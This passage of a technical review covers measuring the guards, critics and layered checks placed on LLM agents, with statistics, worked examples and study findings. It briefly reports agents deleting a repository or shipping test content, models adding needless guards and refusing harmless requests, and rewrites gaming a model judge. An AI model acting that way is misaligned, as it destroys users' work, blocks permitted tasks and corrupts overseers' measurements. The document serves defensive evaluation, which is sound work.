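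A placebo for a pass-or-reject guard could follow the same plan. It would reject as many drafts as the real guard at each level of difficulty and give the same verdict as the real guard on a fixed share of drafts.

Zhang and colleagues also restored the correct pairings in steps of 25%. The student's resemblance to the teacher, on a scale where 1 means identical direction, rose at every step, from 0.399 to 0.460. A guard test could include a half-shuffled arm, since a steady trend is harder to attribute to one unusual shuffle.

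### What an unguarded rerun reveals

Agents often get different results when they repeat a task, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents that receive feedback from a simulated user, contains an accidental rerun control. The simulated user spoke only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts with and without it ran under identical conditions. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) switched between passing and failing. With another model, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did.

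Overall scores also vary when the same set-up is run again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that pass rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, GLM-4.7 without a critic scored 74%, 71% and 66% on three runs of HotPotQA. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes 53.9% of the variation in scores to repeating the same set-up, more than it attributes to differences between set-ups.

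Chance changes like these inflate a guard's recovery rate (r) and disruption rate (d). Suppose an agent always solves 120 of 200 tasks, never solves 40, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 40. It fails 60 tasks in a typical run. A guard rescues 6 of the tasks that the agent never solves, breaks 14 that it always solves, and doesn't change its chance of solving the 40 unpredictable ones.

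| | Chance alone | Guard's own effect | What one comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures recovered, of 60 | 10 (16.7%) | 6 (10.0%) | 16 (26.7%) |
| Successes disrupted, of 140 | 10 (7.1%) | 14 (10.0%) | 24 (17.1%) |
| Net change | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Break-even failure rate | 30% | 50% | 39% |

The net loss of 8 tasks is correct because changes due to chance cancel out on average. However, chance inflates both rates and lowers the break-even rate from 50% to 39%.

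This matters when a developer uses the rates to predict results elsewhere. For an agent that fails 45% of its tasks, the inflated rates give a predicted gain of 2.6 points (0.45 × 26.7 − 0.55 × 17.1), while the guard's own rates give a predicted loss of 1 point. Subtracting the rerun's rates from the guarded arm's rates gives the guard's own rates in this example, but it is only approximate in practice because a real guard may also affect the unpredictable tasks.

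One rerun gives a rough measure of the noise, and several give a better one. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran every baseline three times and used the spread to judge single runs of each proposed improvement. This saves computing power but assumes that the improvement doesn't change how much results vary.

Revisions still vary by chance when the drafts are frozen, so an experiment with frozen drafts should also run the neutral-text arm twice.

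### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose a rail company's assistant answers customers' questions, and the company adds a critic whose rules came from an airline. The company tests the critic on 200 questions with known answers. The assistant drafts each answer once, and 140 drafts are correct. In every guarded arm, the assistant receives a message about each draft and writes a final version. One arm uses a fitted critic, which follows the rail company's own rules. The shuffled arm reassigns that critic's comments among all 200 drafts.

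| Arm | Correct answers | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 140 | – | – |
| Unguarded rerun (new drafts) | 141 | 11 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 136 | 8 | 12 |
| Airline rules | 120 | 7 | 27 |
| Shuffled rail comments | 124 | 6 | 22 |
| Rail rules | 152 | 20 | 8 |

The rerun suggests that 140 was not an unusually lucky or unlucky score. It also shows that 21 results would have changed by chance if the company hadn't frozen the drafts.

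To decide whether the other differences could be chance, the company can use an exact McNemar test. The test ignores every task on which two arms give the same result. If neither arm is better, each remaining task is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

p = 2 × (chance of m or fewer heads in n tosses)

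Here n is the number of tasks on which the arms differ, and m is the smaller of the two counts. If the counts are equal, p is 1. In the code review experiment, GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13, so n is 16 and m is 3. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, 697 (1 + 16 + 120 + 560), or 1.06%, have three heads or fewer. Doubling this gives p = 0.021. Correcting for multiple comparisons raised the p-value to the 0.046 mentioned earlier.

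The comparisons for the rail company are as follows. The counts for two guarded arms come from matching their results task by task, so they can't be calculated from the totals above.

| Comparison | Only the first arm correct | Only the second arm correct | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline rules, no guard | 7 | 27 | −10 points | 0.0008 |
| Neutral text, no guard | 8 | 12 | −2 points | 0.50 |
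| Airline rules, neutral text | 7 | 23 | −8 points | 0.005 |
| Rail rules, airline rules | 38 | 6 | +16 points | under 0.0001 |
| Rail rules, shuffled rail comments | 34 | 6 | +14 points | under 0.0001 |
| Rail rules, no guard | 20 | 8 | +6 points | 0.036 |

The airline critic did worse than no guard. Interruption explains little of the loss, since neutral text did only 2 points worse than no guard, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 2. Most of the harm came from the content of the airline critic's comments, which did 8 points worse than neutral text. The mismatch caused the harm, since the same critic did 16 points better with rail rules.

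To support the full claim, the company needs three of these comparisons, which test airline rules against no guard, neutral text and rail rules. The Holm correction for three comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three pass. The evidence that the fitted critic beats no guard is weaker, and would not be significant after correcting for all six comparisons in the table.

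The rail comments beat their shuffled version by 14 points, but only 6 of those points come from the right comments helping. The other 8 come from the wrong comments doing harm.

If the neutral text had left only 121 correct answers, the presence of the messages, rather than their content, would mostly explain the airline critic's score. Rewriting the rules would then probably not recover most of the lost answers, and the company would do better to send fewer messages.

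### How many tasks a test needs

The required number depends on how often two arms give different results. If c is the share of tasks on which they differ and δ is the net loss to detect, then for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level:

number of tasks ≈ 7.85 × c/δ²

| Tasks on which the arms differ | Tasks needed to detect a 5-point loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 20% | about 630 |
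| 30% | about 940 |

The rail company's airline and no-guard arms differed on 17% of tasks. At that rate, 200 tasks are enough to reliably detect a loss of about 8 points, but detecting a 5-point loss takes about 530. If chance changes between drafts raise that rate by 10 percentage points, detecting a 5-point loss takes about 310 more tasks, so freezing the drafts can save a lot of computing.

If a study runs each of 200 tasks three times, the three results for a task are related, so they can't be treated as results from 600 separate tasks. It is safer to average the runs for each task and then estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks.

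Showing that a guard does no harm takes more than failing to find harm. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared real feedback with a placebo and decided in advance that differences within 2 points either way were too small to matter. They would call the two equivalent only if the whole confidence interval fell inside that range. For one model, the difference was 0.28 points, but the interval ran from −1.41 to 2.03, so even that result narrowly missed the criterion for equivalence.

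### Ways the test can go wrong

A shuffle may leave useful information in place. Liang and colleagues used a placebo that listed which tests had caught which faulty programs, but with the matches scrambled. It kept the number of faults caught, so the model still had a rough measure of its performance. Comparing it with the unscrambled version therefore measures only the value of the detailed matches, as the researchers acknowledge.

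A placebo can also remove too much. In a pilot for *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan's placebo replaced the programming task with a generic prompt and an invented function name, so any real feedback would have outperformed it. İşcan noticed the problem, restored the task and recorded the change.

Generic rules such as "check the dates" can hide the harm of a mismatch because they suit almost any company. If a fully mismatched set of comments would lower the score by 10 points, but 40% of the shuffled comments still apply, the experiment may show a loss of only about 6 points. Before the revisions begin, someone should therefore read the shuffled comments to check whether they still apply.

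The guard should never score the final answers. Liang and colleagues studied language models that write tests to catch faulty programs. When one accepted program supplied the expected answers for both choosing and scoring the tests, a method that altered existing tests seemed to catch 10.6 to 13.4 points more faults. When the researchers kept only the tests on which other accepted programs agreed, the gain shrank to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. A guard that scores the final answers can similarly inflate its measured benefit by rewarding answers for following its advice. Scoring with an answer key or hidden tests that the guard never uses avoids this.

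Tuning a guard on the test tasks also inflates its score, though less obviously. Suppose a team tries six equally good alarm thresholds, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest of the six scores will overstate that threshold's true performance by almost 4 points. To avoid this, the team should choose the threshold on one set of tasks and report results on another.

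It's also a mistake to compare p-values instead of arms. In the rail example, the airline rules differ significantly from no guard and the neutral text doesn't, but only a direct comparison of the two can show whether the airline rules are worse than the neutral text.

A guard can beat random interruptions and still do worse than no guard, as the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested did. To avoid accepting such a guard, İşcan set thresholds in advance. Across 40 hard pairings of a model with a programming problem, real feedback had to lead to at least three more solutions than no intervention, and at least five more than each placebo. If a guard passes only the placebo comparison, its content is better than noise, but the developer should still leave it switched off.

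## What this means for layered defences

Many products use several guards. An agent's proposed action might be checked against a list of forbidden patterns, then by a model, then by a human reviewer. The argument for layering is that different guards miss different things, so a bad output gets through only if every guard misses it. The drawback is that a false alarm from any one guard is enough to flag a good output.

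### What a second guard adds

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different guards miss the same actions. The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a guard should have blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and one AI judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% of them, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent (13.4% × 10.5%).

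Two AI judges made a much weaker pair. Each missed 10.5% alone, so independent judges would both miss 1.1%, but these two missed 5.2%. Yang expresses the overlap as the number of independent layers that would do equally well:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate)/ln(average miss rate)

The average is the geometric mean of the guards' individual miss rates. The rules and the judge together count as about 2.1 layers, while the two judges together count as about 1.3. The figure for the two judges may be lower because they share blind spots, or because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

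A guard's accuracy when used alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other guards. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of bad actions when used alone, yet for each group it caught two or three that the judges had missed.

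These figures don't cover attackers who adapt. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of bad actions in a set from areas the rules weren't written for.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose five guards each flag 3% of good outputs. If their errors are independent, all five pass a good output 0.97⁵ of the time, or 85.9%, so at least one guard flags about 14% of good outputs. The table also assumes that each guard misses 10% of bad outputs.

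| Arrangement of five guards | Bad outputs that get through | Good outputs that meet an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, one objection is enough | 0.001% | 14.1% |
| Identical errors, one objection is enough | 10% | 3% |
| Independent errors, two objections needed | 0.05% | 0.8% |

When guards make correlated errors, adding more of them catches fewer extra bad outputs but also raises fewer extra false alarms. Five copies of the same guard would catch no more than one copy, but they wouldn't raise more false alarms either. Guards combine best when they miss different bad outputs but flag the same good ones, and worst when the reverse is true, so a developer has to measure both kinds of overlap.

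A defence can interfere needlessly without measurably reducing accuracy. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences against false information planted in an assistant's memory, using conversations that contained no attacks. One defence removed suspicious memories before each answer. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit found a good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. Yet accuracy didn't detectably fall with that defence alone or with all four together. The assistant retrieved ten memories per question, so losing one probably seldom mattered.

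Two of the four defences never flagged anything, so this was a mild test of stacking, and it could have missed a loss of two or three points. The full stack also processed 4.5% more text. False alarms can do far more harm in other settings. Bhowmik cites AgentDojo, a benchmark in which one detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

A layer can also make outputs worse without blocking any requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a prompt that primes a model to refuse. With this prompt, the model refused 39 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 when it had no safeguards. Counting only blocked requests would miss this increase.

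### When layers repair or obstruct each other

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, ran a preregistered experiment on an agent that tests practice software for security weaknesses and reports its findings. One layer was a verifier, a second model that checked each finding against its evidence. The other was a set of coded rules that could lower a finding's severity or mark it false, and that controlled how the verifier's verdicts were applied. Each combination of layers ran five times on each of two practice programs.

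| Layers | Precision of the report | Genuine findings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 96.2% |
| Rules only | 0.31 | 100% |
| Verifier only | 0.44 | 98.9% |
| Both | 0.50 | 93.8% |

Precision is the share of reported findings that were genuine. The table gives median precision for only one program, because almost every finding on the other program was genuine in all four arms.

The lower precision with rules alone is probably due to chance rather than harm from a mismatched guard. The rules never marked a finding false in 40 runs, so they had little opportunity to lower precision, and a median of five runs can easily vary this much. The study found no interaction between the layers (p = 0.72), but it was too small to rule one out. The clearest result is that the verifier did the filtering, with 29 rejections.

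Some older checks, which ran in every arm, caused harm by misreading the wording of five genuine findings and marking them false. The verifier restored three of these, while the arms without a verifier couldn't restore any. A second layer can therefore repair some of the harm from a mismatched first layer, provided it is allowed to reverse that layer's decisions.

Layers also interfered with each other. One layer masked sensitive details in the evidence, including a quotation the verifier needed, so the verifier rejected a genuine finding. In earlier runs, a duplicate filter discarded a corrected finding because it looked like the original. Each rule worked as written, so testing the layers separately would not have revealed either problem.

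A model from the same family as the agent decided which findings were genuine, and a planned human check has not yet taken place.

### Instructions, second looks and separate reviewers

The form of a check can matter more than the number of checks. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents, using seven models. The table gives the range of average changes in success rate, in percentage points.

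| Type of check | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Completion gate: the agent must recheck before finishing | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Independent review by a separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The separate critic could run the code but not edit it. It reported problems, and the original agent decided what to change. Reviews raised the total cost by at most 25%, while gates that rejected finished work raised it by 48% to 76%.

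The averages hide losses for particular models. Scores fell in 27 of the 112 results for completion gates, but in only 5 of the 56 for independent review. One gate raised Qwen3.8-Max's Terminal-Bench score by 12 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Each benchmark had only about 30 tasks, so some of these losses are probably chance.

In some runs, the extra checking destroyed good work. One agent, told at the start to verify its work, deleted a code repository to prepare for another test and never fully restored it. Another, asked to recheck before finishing, left test content in the live version. Both models passed the same task without the extra check.

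Adding more critics helped less than adding the first. On Terminal-Bench, one critic raised the success rate from 56.8% to 62.7%, and four raised it to 65.8%. The study used the same model for all its critics, so they may have missed many of the same problems.

Instructions are the weakest layer in the table, and a model may follow an incomplete one instead of taking a precaution it would otherwise have taken. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) gives a possible example. Models wrote programs that update running totals, such as daily sales, and Kothari then fed them records that arrived late, out of order or twice. Of Claude Sonnet 5's programs that passed an ordinary test, 48.2% later produced wrong totals without any error message.

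Kothari then added a recommended design to the prompt, which was to insert a record only if its ID was not already in the stored history. The design didn't cover two copies arriving in the same batch. The smaller model, Haiku 4.5, improved from 52.2% wrong to zero. Sonnet stayed at 54.4%, and all of its failures involved duplicates. Most of its programs checked new records against the history, as instructed, but not against each other.

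| Sonnet's programs with the recommended design | Wrong totals on duplicates | Crashed on duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Checked for duplicates within a batch (67) | 0% | 40.3% |
| Did not check within a batch (133) | 72.2% | 0% |

Kothari concludes that a partial specification can displace a model's own defences. The programs are consistent with that, but Sonnet may have done no worse with the advice than without it. The paired difference was 6.5 points, and its 95% interval, from −1.6 to +16.8, includes zero.

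A plain warning about late and repeated data cut Sonnet's silent errors to 10.5% but raised its crash rate from 9.0% to 37.0%. This was still an improvement, because a crash is easier to notice than a wrong total, but a score that counted only wrong totals would exaggerate the improvement.

### Checking actions instead of answers

A guard that reads only the final answer can't undo what the agent has already done. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of guard with one placed between the agent and its tools. The second guard could block or narrow a request, or remove protected fields from the data before the agent saw them. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on simulated office records.

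| Outcome | Final-answer reviewer | Guard at the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data exposed or forbidden change made | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Task completed | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Allowed work completed safely | 19.7% | 63.0% |

The reviewer model did worse than the guard at the tools on both safety and usefulness. It sometimes replaced useful answers with refusals, and it could raise most of its objections only after the data had reached the agent.

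However, adding the guard at the tools cut task completion across four models from 79.1%, when agents had only written rules in their prompt, to 60.9%. Some of that loss was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy denied or held for approval. Safe completion of allowed work rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

The guard was supposed to let everything through unchanged in only five tasks, so the study can't show how often it would obstruct ordinary work. Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system.

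### How unneeded guards accumulate

Developers often add a guard after a failure and have little reason to remove it later. Software that improves agents automatically can do the same, because it keeps any proposed change that doesn't lower a score. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would add a guard when nothing had gone wrong.

Five models received records from a simple board game and a menu of four possible guards. One guard blocked a "special-rule violation" that the game's move generator could not produce. Each model made 12 proposals for each set of records.

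| Records shown | Proposals that added the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| A real violation, labelled illegal | 60 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with nothing unusual | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with a square repeated in some games | 15 of 60 |

In the last row, the models cited the repeated square as a likely violation, although the records labelled every move legal. Real board games have rules about repetition and occupied squares, and the models seem to have applied one of them here. Eleven of the 15 cases came from a single model, GLM-5.1, so this isn't a rate to expect from models in general.

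Changing any one of three conditions stopped it:

- **The pattern.** Regularities that don't resemble a board-game rule, such as moves along a fixed diagonal, led to no unneeded guards in 180 proposals.
- **The list of rules.** A sentence stating that the labels were authoritative and the rules complete cut the count from 15 to 0.
- **The instruction.** The original prompt described "failing games". A neutral request for whatever guards the records justified also cut the count to 0.

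Even with the neutral wording, the models sometimes added the unneeded guard when they worked in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. The guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after one round and in 11 after four, even though the prompt showed a perfect score each time. Because the guard did nothing, adding it never lowered the score. When the loop accepted a guard only if the model cited a confirmed failure that it would fix, the loop never added the unneeded guard but still added the useful ones.

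The unneeded guard was harmless in this game because it had nothing to block. In a real product, inputs change, and an unneeded guard might start raising false alarms. Periodic review could help, since the models removed the guard 88% of the time when they could look again, even without new information.

### Whether a mechanical check should overrule a model

Asking for a confirmed failure requires some way to confirm it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that coded checks should have the last word, so that a mechanical rejection always overrides a model's approval. Wahi ran software that repeatedly rewrote the prompts of agents that review contracts and code. A model judging those rewrites reads text that another model has revised to get its approval, whereas persuasive wording has no effect on a coded check.

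Over about 50 rounds, the mechanical checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the model judge but then lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. There was no comparison run without the checks, so the count doesn't show how much they improved the final system.

The objection is that the mechanical check may be the part that fits badly, and then nothing can correct it. Wahi's own records contain examples. One check required at least 50% word overlap between the passage an agent quoted and a reference passage, so it failed correct answers that left out standard boilerplate. Another check allowed two edits and one new example per round, but the model writing the changes had been told it could make four edits and add three examples. Two of the 13 rejections fit that pattern.

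A coded step can also approve something it should have rejected. In an early version, a rewrite deleted a judge's scoring guide, and the judge's replies became unreadable. The software replaced each missing score with a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the broken prompt as the best.

Mechanical checks should be final when they measure the important thing directly, such as whether a program runs or whether a payment exceeds a limit. Word overlap is only a rough measure of a good answer, so an answer rejected on that basis should go to another reviewer. In the security-testing experiment, the verifier could restore genuine findings only because it could overrule the coded checks, which is the opposite of the order Wahi recommends. The formally checked retail rules described earlier also applied a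 policy exactly, yet fewer tasks succeeded with them in place.

### Testing the design advice

The pilot of 50 to 100 tasks that Vasudev and colleagues recommend for estimating the break-even rate p* can catch a guard that does serious harm, but it is likely to miss small losses that add up across several guards. If results with and without the guard differ on 17% of tasks, as in the rail example, 50 tasks can reliably detect a loss of about 16 points and 100 tasks a loss of about 12. Five guards that each lower results by 3 points would probably all pass their own pilots and together lower results by up to 15. The whole stack therefore needs its own comparison with no guard. Both the pilots and this comparison should use the product's own tasks and model.

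Removing layers one at a time shows which ones are worth keeping. Millstone and colleagues instead added protections in steps, using the same agent and tasks.

| Protections in place | Runs with no exposure or forbidden change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on which records the agent can reach | 46.7% | 75.1% |
| Plus removal of protected fields | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Plus masking and limits on changes | 88.6% | 65.7% |
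| Plus masking of sensitive patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% |

The last step added 11 points of protection without visibly reducing task completion, while each of the two steps before it reduced completion by 4 or 5 points. The order of the layers affects these figures, because an early layer gets credit for anything a later one would also have caught. Overlap can also make removal tests misleading. If two guards catch the same errors, removing either one seems harmless, even though removing both would let those errors through. Developers should therefore remove one guard and retest before considering the next.

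Choosing among finished answers avoids pushing an agent off a good path. Vasudev and colleagues recommend it when the disruption rate is higher than the recovery rate, since an intervention then helps only an agent that fails more than half the time. But the gain depends on the quality of the choice. If two runs give different results on a share c of tasks, and the selector picks the right one with probability q, then:

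gain = c × (q − ½)

For Qwen on HotPotQA, a perfect selector would have gained 11 points, which implies a c of about 22%. A selector that is right 70% of the time would gain only 4.4 points, and one that guesses would gain nothing. Running each task twice roughly doubles the cost, while the separate critics in the harness study gained 4 to 10 points and added at most 25% to the cost. Selection is therefore a good replacement for a disruptive critic but not for a good one. It is also unsuitable for actions that an agent can't safely repeat, such as sending a payment.

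A guard's authority should match its reliability. A new guard can start by only logging its flags, then send warnings that can be ignored, and gain the power to block once tests on the actual product show that its flags are usually right. The critics in the harness study could not edit the work, and they rarely lowered a score. By contrast, GPT-5.5 made the final changes to Claude's programs and broke 13 that worked. The checks in *GuardianAgentBench* closely fitted known failures, and they did little damage even though they could block. Referring doubtful cases to a person is a middle course, but it works only if someone is available to decide them. In Yang's study, five conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss.

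The whole stack needs retesting whenever the model changes. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), the same full set of guards made one model more resistant to attack and another less resistant. The model inside the guard can change too. When Yang requested one version of a judge, the provider supplied a different one for 50 of 112 batches, and in most of those only a version field in the logs showed the substitution. Recording the version with every verdict makes such changes visible.

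How much disruption to accept depends on the harm that a guard prevents. It helps to set that amount first and then compare guards within it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) does this by comparing filters at matched rates of refusing harmless requests. A company that can accept losing 2% of its good answers, and that runs five guards with independent errors, can let each guard spoil only about 0.4% if it divides the allowance equally. It might instead give most of the allowance to a guard against irreversible payments and almost none to a filter for tone.
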